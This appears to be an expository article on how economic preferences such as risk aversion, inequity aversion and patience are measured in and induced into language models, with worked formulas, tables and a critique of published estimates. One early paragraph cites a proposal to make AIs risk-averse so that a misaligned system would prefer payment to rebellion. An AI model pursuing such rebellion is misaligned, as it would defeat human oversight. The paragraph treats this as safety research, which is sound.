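# Measuring and Inducing Economic Preferences in Language Models: Which Constructs Hold Up, and How Prompts Are Validated

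## From a theory of preference to a task or a prompt

Economists describe people by a handful of preferences: how much risk they will bear for a higher expected gain, how much money they will give up to make a division more equal, and how long they will wait for a larger reward. Since about 2023, a fast-growing body of research has tested large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for the same preferences. These models learn from enormous amounts of text how to continue any text they are given, which is called the prompt.

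Interest in these preferences is partly practical, because language models negotiate for people, process the information lenders use to make decisions, and advise households on saving. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that people who delegate such work cannot state their preferences in advance for every decision that will come up. When the instructions leave a tradeoff open, the model still makes a choice, and one project is to measure the default preferences that these choices reveal.

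To induce a preference, a researcher decides beforehand what it should be and tries to produce it by adding a sentence to the prompt, training the model further (fine-tuning), or changing its internal computation. Economists do this when they want cheap stand-ins for human subjects. For instance, in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) told models to care only about equity. People who worry about safety might also induce preferences. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources, so that a system whose goals conflict with ours would prefer a good chance of a modest payment to a poorer chance of a successful rebellion.

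Researchers can succeed at measuring a model's preferences without being able to induce them, or the reverse. A model may have a stable default that no prompt shifts, or it may follow every prompt and have no stable default. But both projects rely on an elicitation task, a standard choice problem from which the researcher infers the preference, and these tasks come from a theory.

### Preferences and utility functions

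The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this agent prefers X to Y". Researchers cannot observe these evaluations directly, so they infer them from the agent's answers or choices. Psychologists call properties inferred in this way constructs, and risk aversion and other economic preferences are examples.

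The inference works only if the choices are consistent. Economists usually require that the agent can rank any two options (completeness) and that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C (transitivity). In a stock example of intransitive preferences, a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each swap to a stamp she likes better. A dealer can repeat these swaps until she runs out of money. After every three swaps, she has the stamp she started with and thirty cents less.

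If the choices are consistent, an economist can use a utility function, which assigns a number to each option so that the preferred option always has the higher number. If choices between gambles also meet some further conditions, the utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Economists once thought these numbers measured pleasure, but since Vilfredo Pareto's work early in the twentieth century they have treated them only as a record of how the options rank. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preference by choice alone, with no reference to mental states. Most economists did not follow him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

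Samuelson's proposal suits language models rather well, since it lets a researcher measure a model's preferences without first settling whether the model has a mind. But if a preference is only a pattern in choices, the choices have to show that pattern. If a model picks whichever option is listed first, safe or risky, a researcher can still calculate how often it chooses the safe one, but that average does not describe a preference between safety and risk.

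### Measuring risk aversion

Suppose a gamble pays 20 tokens of play money with probability one half and nothing otherwise. A researcher repeatedly asks a chooser to pick between this gamble and a sure amount, which starts at one token and goes up. The chooser takes the gamble at first and switches to the sure amount at some point. The switching point is the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the chooser values as much as the gamble.

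For a risk-neutral chooser utility is simply the number of tokens, so the gamble is worth ½ × 20 = 10 and the switch comes at 10. Now let utility be the square root of the number of tokens. The gamble's utility is ½ × √20, or about 2.24, and the sure amount with that same utility is 2.24 squared, which is 5. This chooser gives up half of the gamble's expected value to be rid of the risk. The square root is one member of a family. If utility is proportional to x¹⁻ʳ, with r below 1, the certainty equivalent of this gamble is

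20 × (½)^(1/(1−r)),

where r is the coefficient of relative risk aversion: zero for the risk-neutral chooser, 0.5 for the square root, negative for someone who likes risk. Forethought illustrates the preference it wants with an AI that takes $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing. By the same formula, with 100 in place of 20, any r above about 0.24 is enough for that. Quite mild risk aversion, in other words.

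The best-known task for estimating r is a multiple price list, a menu of paired lotteries that the subject goes through row by row. In the version of Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, option A pays $2.00 or $1.60 and option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. The payoffs stay the same in all ten rows. Only the chance of the higher payoff changes, from one in ten in the first row to certainty in the last. Some of the rows look like this:

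| Row | Chance of the higher payoff | Expected payoff of A | Expected payoff of B | A is the better choice if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 | r is above −0.15 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 | r is above 0.15 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 | r is above 0.41 |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 | r is above 0.68 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 | never |

A risk-neutral subject chooses A four times and then switches to B. Six safe choices imply an r between 0.41 and 0.68, and the square-root utility function falls near the middle of that range. The last row checks comprehension, because no degree of risk aversion justifies choosing a sure $2.00 over a sure $3.85. With these small stakes, about two thirds of the human subjects made more than four safe choices. Some switched back and forth between A and B (28 of 212 in the first round), so Holt and Laury used the total number of safe choices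 as their measure rather than the row of the first switch.

### Measuring fairness and patience

The standard tasks for measuring fairness are two games about dividing a sum of money. In the dictator game, one player decides how much to give the other, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the first player (the proposer) offers a share and the second (the responder) accepts or refuses it. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. If players cared only about their own earnings, dictators would give nothing and responders would accept any positive offer, but people do neither. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) reports that in almost every ultimatum study, the vast majority of offers were between 40% and 50% of the sum, and responders frequently refused low offers.

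Their explanation is inequity aversion, a willingness to give up payoff in order to reduce the difference between one's own payoff and another's. For two players i and j with payoffs xᵢ and xⱼ they write the utility of player i as

Uᵢ(x) = xᵢ − αᵢ max{xⱼ − xᵢ, 0} − βᵢ max{xᵢ − xⱼ, 0}, with βᵢ ≤ αᵢ and 0 ≤ βᵢ < 1.

The first term is the player's own money. The second is the loss from being behind, and the third is the loss from being ahead. Only one of these losses can be above zero at a time. Fehr and Schmidt call being behind disadvantageous inequality and being ahead advantageous inequality. Later papers, including *LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024), call α the envy parameter and β the guilt parameter. The condition βᵢ ≤ αᵢ expresses the assumption that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead.

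Each game provides evidence about a different parameter. A dictator who is ahead and gives away one dollar loses that dollar but narrows the gap by two, so giving raises the dictator's utility exactly when β exceeds one half. A responder who accepts a share s below one half gets utility s − α(1 − 2s), while refusing gives zero, so the responder should refuse any share below α/(1 + 2α). That threshold is 20% of the sum when α = 1/3 and 30% when α = 0.75. The proposer's offer is harder to interpret, because a generous offer may come from guilt or from a selfish proposer's fear of refusal. The dictator game was designed largely to remove that fear.

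The function has known defects even for people. It implies that a dictator gives either nothing or exactly half, but in one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 60% of the subjects gave something in between. A loss that grows faster than the gap would fix this but would make the function more complicated. Language models can also violate the condition βᵢ ≤ αᵢ. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, play both games for $100. It consistently gave $50 as dictator, and as responder it accepted as little as $1 in all 100 runs. These choices imply a β of at least one half and an α of about 0.01. The condition may hold only for people, or the model may have treated the games as separate exercises and given each a stock answer, in which case the two numbers do not describe a single preference.

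Patience is simpler to model. A discount factor is the value today of one unit that arrives one period later. Someone who finds $100 in a year as good as $90 now has a yearly discount factor of 0.9. If that factor is constant, $100 in ten years is worth 0.9¹⁰ × 100, or about $35, today. Many studies find that people discount the distant future less steeply than this, so Ross and colleagues use a hyperbolic formula, x/(1 + kd), for an amount x after a delay d. A value of k that also makes $100 in one year worth $90 puts $100 in ten years at about $47. Their task resembles the one for certainty equivalents. The model chooses between $1,000 at some date between one month and fifty years away and different smaller amounts now, until its choice switches. The task has no agreed right answer, because a sensible person would look at interest rates first. A high measured discount rate may therefore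 reflect a belief about interest rates rather than impatience.

### How a language model makes a choice

A language model reads and writes text in units that are also called tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. (They have nothing to do with the play money above.) Given a prompt, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. A rule known as softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the program draws the next token accordingly. If uᵢ is the logit of token i, the probability of that token is

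P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and τ is the temperature, a setting that the user can often choose. Suppose the prompt describes two portfolios and demands the reply "A" or "B" only, and suppose the logits are 2 for "A" and 1 for "B" with everything else negligible. At temperature 1 the model answers "A" in about 73% of runs; at temperature 0.5, in about 88%; as the temperature approaches zero, practically always. Temperature thus alters how often the model departs from its favourite answer without altering which answer that is.

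Daniel McFadden introduced this formula to economics in the 1970s to estimate people's utilities from noisy choices. Buchanan and Foster prove that the match is exact, with logits as the utilities and temperature as the scale of the noise. Econometricians have to estimate people's utilities because they are hidden, but a researcher can read a model's logits directly if its weights are public. If a company keeps the weights secret, the researcher can ask the model the same question many times and count the answers.

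Having logits is not enough to show that a language model has preferences, because the formula applies to any next token, including the one after "The capital of France is". Buchanan and Foster therefore treat consistency as something to test rather than a consequence of the architecture. The match also concerns a choice that the model makes in a single token. If the model first writes out its reasoning, the final logits of "A" and "B" depend on that text and may differ between runs.

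Following induced value theory, experimental economists pay subjects according to their choices, which gives them a reason to choose as they really would. A language model can't be paid in this sense, and an amount such as "$3.85" in its prompt is only text. Wang and colleagues looked at twelve published experiments with language models and found that four described a hypothetical payment scheme in the prompt, six did not, and two did so for only some tasks. They doubt that this matters much, because payment is meant to discourage untruthful answers, and a model that may have no utility function of its own has little reason to answer untruthfully.

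That deals with lying, but people also answer hypothetical questions inaccurately without lying. When Holt and Laury multiplied all payoffs by twenty and paid them, the average number of safe choices rose from 5.2 to 6.0. When the larger payoffs were hypothetical, the average was 4.9. The obvious human benchmark for a language model, the hypothetical answer, is therefore a poor guide to what people do when stakes are large. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) tests whether a model's risk attitude changes when its payoffs are tied to something. It first measures certainty equivalents in play tokens alone, then ties the tokens to processor cores, to steering of the model's helpfulness, or to money for a human whom the model represents.

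### What makes a measure or a prompt valid

A price list yields a number for any person or model that completes it. Whether that number measures risk aversion is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a task or prompt captures the construct it is named after and not something else. Psychologists have divided construct validity into parts, and research on risk illustrates each one.

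A measure must first be reliable, because a result that changes with every repetition can't tell us what someone prefers. Holt and Laury had most of their subjects fill in the small-stakes list twice, with a high-stakes round in between. In the main sessions, subjects made an average of 5.2 safe choices the first time and 5.3 the second. Almost half of those who had faced high real stakes made the same number of safe choices both times, and about as many changed their number by one. Repeating an identical prompt to a model at temperature zero is a very weak version of this test, because the model runs nearly the same computation again.

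Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same construct, and measures of risk aversion agree poorly even in people. Researchers can infer risk aversion from the price at which someone would buy or sell a lottery ticket, but people ask more for a ticket they own than they would offer to buy it. Holt and Laury describe an experiment by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata in which buying prices implied risk aversion and selling prices implied risk seeking. It would be unfair to expect language models to show agreement that human subjects don't, but the disagreement means that a single task can't establish whether a model is risk averse.

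A measure may also pick up a related construct. Discriminant validity is a measure's ability to distinguish such constructs, and the price list is weak here because its rows differ only in their probabilities. Suppose a chooser has no aversion to risk but treats a 50% chance as if it were 44%. In row 5, this chooser values A at $1.78 and B at $1.75 and so takes A, the safe option, and the researcher records them as slightly risk-averse. Probability distortion is a separate construct, so Ross and colleagues fit it with its own function.

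Predictive validity is the extent to which the answers forecast what the same chooser does outside the task, when something else is at stake. In Holt and Laury's study, 93 people filled in the list at twenty times the basic stakes, first hypothetically and then for cash. Only 42 made the same number of safe choices both times. Another 44 became more cautious when the money was real and 7 became less cautious, so where the hypothetical answers were wrong, they usually understated caution.

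Inducing a preference requires everything that measuring one does, plus a manipulation check, which is a separate test of whether the treatment changed the construct it was meant to change. Suppose the sentence "You are risk-averse" raises a model's safe choices on the price list from four to six. If the sentence gave the model something like a utility function with r between 0.41 and 0.68, the model should also value the even chance of 20 play tokens at between about 2.3 and 6.2 tokens. (This assumes that r does not depend on the size of the stakes, although in people it does.) If the model instead names 9 tokens, or half a token, the sentence has changed its answers to the price list without giving it the preference those answers seemed to show.

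But while the same sentence may change how the model weighs gains against risks, it also reveals which answer the researcher hopes for, and the safe option in a price list is easy to spot. Experimental economists worry about much fainter hints. They call it an experimenter demand effect when subjects guess a study's purpose and behave accordingly, and Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which the words "Note that he relies on you" were enough to make people more generous. Researchers can try to conceal a study's purpose from human subjects, but a prompt that names the preference states that purpose outright.

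The crudest form of compliance is easy to catch, because a model that takes option A in all ten rows makes a choice in the last row that no risk-averse chooser would make. A capable model will not make that mistake. It can work out what a textbook risk-averse agent would choose in every row and answer to match, so its list will look just like that of an agent with the preference. The comparison therefore has to include problems in which the model cannot easily tell which option the word "risk-averse" favours, and problems about fairness or patience, where the word should make no difference. If the choices agree everywhere, including on these problems, then perhaps there is no further fact to worry about, as one might argue following Samuelson. The manipulation check does not solve the problem by itself, because the model answers it with "You are risk-averse" still in its prompt.

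## Estimating default preferences from choices

Researchers measure a model's default preferences with prompts that don't tell it what to prefer. Economists often use structural estimation for such measurements. They choose a utility function with a few unknown parameters, add an assumption about why a chooser sometimes departs from its favourite option, and find the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable. Holt and Laury's count of safe choices needs less theory, but it only places a subject's risk aversion in an interval and only works for their ten pairs of lotteries. Structural estimation can summarise hundreds of different choices in one number, though that number means little if the assumed utility function is wrong.

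Buchanan and Foster estimated risk aversion this way, and Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) did the same for inequity aversion in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper.

### Softmax as a random utility model

In a random utility model, a chooser adds a random shock to the value of each option and takes the option with the highest total. For a language model the options are tokens. Let the total for token i be

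Uᵢ = uᵢ + τεᵢ,

where uᵢ is the logit, τ is the temperature and εᵢ is the shock, drawn separately for each token. Suppose the shocks follow the standard Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a value below x is exp(−e⁻ˣ). Token i wins if the shock of every rival j is smaller than εᵢ + (uᵢ − uⱼ)/τ. For a given value x of εᵢ, the probability of this is a product with one factor per rival:

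exp(−e⁻ˣ · exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ)).

To allow for all possible values of εᵢ, multiply the product by the density of the Gumbel distribution, e⁻ˣ exp(−e⁻ˣ), and integrate over x. The exponents add up, so the integrand is e⁻ˣ exp(−Ke⁻ˣ) with

K = Σⱼ exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ).

The sum now includes token i itself, whose term of 1 comes from the density. Substituting t = e⁻ˣ turns the integral into the integral of e⁻ᴷᵗ from zero to infinity, which is 1/K. This equals exp(uᵢ/τ) divided by the sum of exp(uⱼ/τ) over all tokens, which is the softmax rule.

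The log odds of answering "A" rather than "B" are therefore (u_A − u_B)/τ. The shock here represents only the randomness of sampling, whereas in studies of people it represents everything about the chooser that the economist can't see. If a model values a portfolio differently when the question is reworded, the logits themselves have changed, and no assumption about shocks will account for it.

### Estimating risk aversion from portfolios

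Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between two portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation (roughly, how far the return typically differs from its average). The prompt asked which portfolio the model preferred and ended with "I choose Option", so that the next token was the choice. None of the models wrote out any reasoning before answering. Seven of the models have public weights, and the other five, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, are proprietary.

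Assume that a return of x percent has utility x − βx². The average of x is the expected return μ, and the average of x² is the variance plus the squared mean, so the value of a portfolio is

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²).

A positive β means risk aversion, zero means that only the expected return matters, and a negative β means risk seeking. The logit of each answer should be κV plus a shared constant. The scale κ measures how strongly the model's choice depends on value, in logits per percentage point of return. When κ is large, even a small difference in value makes one answer much more probable than the other.

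For the open models, β comes from an ordinary regression. The gap between the two logits should equal κ times the difference in μ, minus κβ times the difference in σ² + μ². The regression estimates κ and κβ, and dividing the second by the first gives β. For the proprietary models, Buchanan and Foster posed 400 pairs in both orders, asked each question 20 times, and fitted the same formula to the counts of answers.

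Each pair of options has to be shown in both orders because many models favour an option for its position in the list. If a model adds a fixed bonus to the first option, the bonus has the same sign in both orders, while the difference in value changes sign. Taking half the difference between the two logit gaps therefore removes the bonus.

A portfolio with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation has a value of 5 − 125β, and one with a 9% return and a 30% standard deviation has a value of 9 − 981β. The riskier portfolio is better if 856β is less than 4, which means a β below about 0.0047. Qwen 3 14B, an open model from Alibaba with an estimated β of 0.003, should therefore choose the riskier portfolio, while Google's Gemma 2, with an estimated β of 0.008, should choose the safer one.

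How reliably they should do so depends on κ. At temperature 1, with the effect of order removed, the fitted formula gives Qwen a 68% chance of taking the risky portfolio and Gemma 2 a 66% chance of taking the safe one. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B is more risk-averse than Gemma 2 as measured by β, which is 0.009, but it would take the safe portfolio only 54% of the time because its κ is 0.039.

All twelve estimates of β were positive, ranging from about 0.003 to 0.011. If we assume that the portfolio is everything the chooser owns, we can convert β to a coefficient of relative risk aversion, like the r of the price list. Near a return of zero, this coefficient is about 200β, so the models range from 0.6 to 2.3. But it would be a mistake to rank the models against Holt and Laury's subjects, because Holt and Laury calculated r from the prizes alone, not from a subject's whole wealth.

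The estimates for the open models hardly depend on which pairs of portfolios were used. Buchanan and Foster had selected pairs that separate the effects of return and risk as cleanly as possible. When they drew pairs at random instead, the largest β, that of Ministral 3, fell only from 0.0114 to 0.0100. But the formula fit the random pairs much less well, explaining 48% to 71% of the variation in logit gaps, compared with 89% to 98% for the selected pairs. The selection favours pairs that differ a lot, and almost any sensible formula does well on those. So β seems to summarise the models' broad tradeoff between return and risk, but it is a poorer guide to how they choose between portfolios that are nearly alike.

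### Testing whether the choices are consistent

Any set of choices, even an inconsistent one, will produce some β. Buchanan and Foster therefore also ran six tests based on economists' axioms of rational choice and scored each from 0 to 1.

Completeness is the probability that the model answers with one of the offered letters. The monotonicity test offers two portfolios, and the model should favour the one with both the higher return and the lower risk. Under transitivity, a model that ranks A above B and B above C in separate prompts should also rank A above C. The continuity test changes a portfolio in small steps, from one the model ranks below a reference portfolio to one it ranks above, and checks that the model's preference switches along the way.

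In the reflexivity test, both letters describe the same portfolio, so each should get half of the probability. The test of independence of irrelevant alternatives adds a third option that is worse than both A and B on return and on risk, which should leave the odds between A and B unchanged. Within a single prompt, softmax guarantees something close to this, because the odds between two answers depend only on their own logits. A failure means that adding the third option changed those logits.

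All twelve models scored 1.000 on monotonicity and on continuity. The other four scores, with the estimates of κ and β, were as follows:

| Model | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Independence | κ | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.632 | 0.003 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.311 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 1.482 | 0.004 |
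| Ministral 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.098 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.249 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.162 | 0.005 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.393 | 0.004 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.284 | 0.005 |
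| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.381 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.488 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 1.044 | 0.004 |

The models rank portfolios quite consistently. Claude 4.5 Haiku violates transitivity most often, in about one in seven testable chains, and no other model does so in more than one in twenty. The low scores are all for reflexivity and independence, where a change that should be irrelevant alters the odds of a choice. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not.

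They also argue that the failures of reflexivity have no economic consequence, because it doesn't matter which letter the model picks when both portfolios are the same. But their appendix shows that an option's place in the list also influenced choices between different portfolios. When one option offered a higher return at a higher risk, the open models picked the same place in both orders in 14% of cases, which means that place rather than content decided the choice. The share was 42% when the two options were about equally good by the formula, and zero when one option was plainly better.

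The portfolios from the worked example fall into the tradeoff group. Qwen 3 14B gives the first option an average bonus of 1.38 logits, while the difference in value between the two portfolios adds only 0.74 logits. The fitted values therefore imply that it will tend to choose whichever portfolio comes first. Its β of 0.003 leads it to choose the risky portfolio when averaged over both orders, but a user who asks only once may well get the opposite answer.

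### Sharp choices and low scores

Gemma 4 looks like the least coherent model in the table and Llama 3.1 8B like one of the most coherent. Most of that contrast comes from how the indices work. Both the reflexivity and the independence index have the form

2 / (1 + exp(|d|)),

where d is an unwanted difference in logits. For reflexivity it is the gap between two letters that stand for the same portfolio, and for independence it is the change in the log odds after the third option appears. But a logit is worth very different amounts to different models. Suppose an irrelevant detail shifts the relative value of two options by one percentage point of return. With its κ of 1.482, Gemma 4 would score 0.37. Llama 3.1 8B would score 0.98 for the same disturbance, since its choices hardly respond to one percentage point of anything.

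Running the formula backwards gives the d behind each score, and dividing by κ expresses it in points of return:

| | Gemma 4 31B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity index | 0.000 | 0.836 |
| Implied shift, in points of return | more than 7 | 8.6 |
| Independence index | 0.122 | 0.920 |
| Implied shift, in points of return | 1.8 | 4.2 |

The very large difference between the models nearly disappears on reflexivity. Gemma 4's score is zero to four decimal places, which gives only a lower limit for its shift. On independence, the order is reversed, and the third option changes Llama's valuations more than twice as much as Gemma's.

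These figures are only rough estimates because the published indices are averages over many menus. The index is a curved function of d, so the d inferred from an average index is lower than the average d. The gap is larger for a model whose disturbances vary a lot from menu to menu.

Actual choices support the same conclusion, though. On the tradeoff menus, option order decided 4.4% of Gemma 4's choices, the lowest share among the seven open models, and 14.4% of Llama 3.1 8B's. Gemma's order bias is large when the two portfolios are identical and small when they differ. Over the estimation menus, it averages 0.57 logits in favour of the second option, equivalent to about 0.4 points of return. Llama's averages 0.17 logits in favour of the first, but this is equivalent to about 4.5 points because its choices respond so weakly to return.

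Sharpness alone doesn't fully explain the independence scores. In a side experiment, Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned three copies of Llama 3.1 8B to the same β but to κ values of 1, 2 and 4. As κ rose, the independence index fell from 0.948 to 0.857 and then to 0.496. The last score would have been about 0.80 if the disturbance had stayed the same in points of return, so the most decisive copy was also more easily disturbed. For the OpenAI and Anthropic models, the researchers had to estimate the odds from a limited number of answers. Two batches of answers will differ a little by chance even if the true odds never change, and this lowers the independence score.

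Anyone comparing models should therefore report such disturbances in units of return, along with the share of choices they reverse. The raw index is still useful to someone who samples from one model at temperature 1 and wants to know how much the probabilities will move.

### Dictators and pies

Cook and colleagues applied the same random utility model to fairness. They tested ten open models, including Llama 4, Gemma 3 and several from Mistral and Microsoft, in a variant of the dictator game. Player A offers a proportion p of a pot to player B, who can accept or reject it. If B rejects the offer, A keeps the whole pot, so a selfish A offers zero.

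For comparison, eight of the models also played the pie game, in which A divides the pot into two parts and B chooses which part to take. A selfish A should divide the pot equally, because B will take the larger part. The models offered about half. Cook and colleagues treat this game as a sanity check, but a model that answers "half" to every question about sharing would pass without any reasoning.

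Results varied more in the dictator game. OLMo 2 and Phi 4 again offered about half, Gemma 3 always offered nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick seldom offered much. The two Mistral Small models and Llama 4 Scout ranged from almost nothing to about half, depending on the perspective from which the prompt described the game. The size of the pot made no meaningful difference for any of the models. Cook and colleagues regard this stability as evidence of consistent preferences. It may be, but a fixed rule of offering half would produce the same result.

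They then estimated a version of Fehr and Schmidt's utility function. As a function of the offer p, it is

v(p) = (1 − p) − α max(1 − 2p, 0) − β max(2p − 1, 0).

This formula swaps the usual notation, in which α is the envy parameter and β the guilt parameter. Here α multiplies the term for offers below half, which leave A ahead, so it measures guilt, and β measures envy. The published estimates are also logarithms. It is therefore easy to make a mistake when comparing them with human figures, and Cook and colleagues seem to have made one.

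Cook and colleagues take their human figures from *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022), which combined 85 estimates from 26 articles. The averages were 0.426 for envy and 0.290 for guilt, with logarithms of −0.85 and −1.24. Cook and colleagues give the human values as −0.86 for α and −0.71 for β. The α value is evidently the human figure for envy, though they compare it with the models' guilt. The β value doesn't match the logarithm of either average. It also doesn't match those in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (2022), a larger revision by the same two economists, which puts envy at 0.467 and guilt at 0.331.

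With the logarithms undone and the human averages in the right columns, the comparison is this:

| | Guilt | Envy |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 3.68 | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.59 | 2.29 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.32 | 1.75 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 2.02 | 1.86 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 1.81 | 1.66 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 1.63 | 1.72 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.53 | 2.09 |
| Phi 4 | 1.48 | 1.82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.17 | 3.30 |
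| Human average in Nunnari and Pozzi | 0.29 | 0.43 |

Gemma 3 is missing because its answers never varied, so there was nothing to fit. The correction makes the models look even less like people. Eight of the nine have a guilt parameter above 1, which Fehr and Schmidt had ruled out for people because it implies that someone who is ahead would throw away their own money just to reduce the lead. In people, envy exceeds guilt less regularly than Fehr and Schmidt assumed. It did so in only 44 of the 81 pairs of human estimates that Nunnari and Pozzi collected. The combination of high guilt and hardly any envy that Wang and colleagues observed in GPT-4o is therefore less odd than it looked.

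### What an equal split can show

With this utility function, a dictator gives nothing if guilt is below one half and exactly half if it is above. If g is guilt and e is envy, the slope of v is 2g − 1 at every offer below half and −(1 + 2e) at every offer above it. A guilt parameter of 3.68 therefore predicts the same offer as any other value above one half.

An equal split therefore implies only that guilt is above one half. Values of 0.51 and 3.68 predict the same offer, and so does a rule of dividing everything equally. That rule doesn't weigh one's own money against the gap, so it isn't a preference in the sense that the formula describes.

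Cook and colleagues obtain exact numbers because real offers vary, and they model the variation as noise of size λ. This doesn't solve the problem, because the offers determine only two quantities and there are three unknowns, g, e and λ. The probability of an offer depends on v/λ, and v consists of two straight lines that meet at the equal split. The offers therefore determine only each line's slope relative to the noise, which is (2g − 1)/λ on one side and (1 + 2e)/λ on the other. Multiplying λ, g − ½ and e + ½ by the same number leaves the probability of every offer unchanged.

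The published estimates for Phi 4 are a guilt of 1.48, an envy of 1.82 and a λ of 0.31. A guilt of 0.99, an envy of 0.66 and a λ of 0.16 fit its offers equally well, as do a guilt of 0.71, no envy and a λ of 0.07. The offers alone cannot have determined the published values, so something else must have influenced them, perhaps the starting point of the fitting routine. The offers don't determine the size of λ either, although Cook and colleagues cite its small value as a sign that the utility function explains the models' behaviour well.

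A model that usually offers half behaves as if its guilt parameter were above one half, and the human average is below that. The choices therefore still support the claim that most of these models are more averse to being ahead than the average person, but the size of the difference is unknown. The estimates of envy lack this support, because the only evidence about envy in this game is how rarely a model offers more than half. Measuring envy requires a responder who can give up money to reject a low offer.

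The older study by Ross and colleagues has the same problem, though it arises differently. They set guilt equal to one minus the average share that a model offered in the ultimatum game, so an equal split always yields 0.5 and more generous offers yield lower estimates. GPT-3.5 Turbo offered 62% on average and gets a guilt of 0.38, while GPT-4 offered 46% and gets 0.54. The formula would be correct for a task that finds the amount s at which someone is indifferent between keeping the whole pot P and a division in which both players get s. That person's guilt is 1 − s/P. An offer in the ultimatum game is not such a point of indifference, so their finding that guilt is higher in models than in people has little support.

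A dictator game can measure guilt if the cost of giving varies. If each dollar the dictator gives up adds m dollars to the other player's payoff, it narrows the gap by 1 + m dollars, so the dictator prefers to give when guilt exceeds 1/(1 + m). This threshold is one quarter when m is 3 and three quarters when m is one third. A series of such games with different values of m works like a price list for guilt. It can also reveal whether a model is simply halving the money. With $100 and an m of 3, a dictator who minds inequality enough to give will hand over $25, leaving both players with $75. A model that halves the money will hand over $50 and end up with a third of what the other player gets.

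### Whether the model understands the game

Estimates of this kind also assume that the chooser understands the task. Models in 2024 could not be assumed to, so Ross and colleagues made each model pass a competence test before they estimated its preferences. For the ultimatum game, a model had to work out what both players would receive. For gambles, its answers within one list had to have a single switching point. For delayed payments, it had to value money less the later it came and prefer some money to none. The pass mark in the ultimatum game and the gambles was 80% of valid responses.

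Six of the nine models passed the test for the ultimatum game, three passed it for delayed payments, and only two, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, passed it for gambles. Four of the six models that failed on delayed payments preferred $0 now to some amount of money later. Without the test, Ross and colleagues would have had to report these four models as extremely impatient.

Current models can do the arithmetic in those tests, but a model that does it correctly can still misjudge the situation. Llama 2 13B passed the test for the ultimatum game and then, as responder, refused every offer, which made its envy parameter too large to plot. In the dictator game of Cook and colleagues, Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% partly on the ground that offers of 40% to 50% are "commonly accepted". Acceptance matters in the ultimatum game but is irrelevant here, because the dictator keeps everything if the other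 player refuses. A stated reason may not be the real one, but if this one guided Phi 4's offer, the estimate of its guilt rests partly on a misreading of the rules. A better competence test for this game would ask what player A receives if player B says no.

A choice can fail to reflect a preference for reasons other than misreading, and games with several rounds add more of these reasons. A model that takes too much from a shared resource may be selfish, or it may not have looked beyond the current round. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate a model's preferences and its decision-making limits together. Their utility function covers the model's own payoff, the payoffs of others, inequality and damage to the environment. They also fit a discount on later rounds, the probability that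 the model plans only one step ahead, the precision of its choices, a tendency to repeat its last action and occasional lapses.

They applied this to three social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by contributing less or taking more but everyone loses if all do so. The models played under persona prompts, so the estimates describe induced preferences, not defaults. Allowing for errors improved the prediction of choices not used in the fitting. Abels and colleagues also estimated preferences from the models' answers to fifteen established elicitation tasks. Those estimates did not consistently predict how the models played the dilemmas, whereas estimates from one dilemma helped somewhat to predict play in the others.

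## Prompts for fairness, efficiency and self-interest

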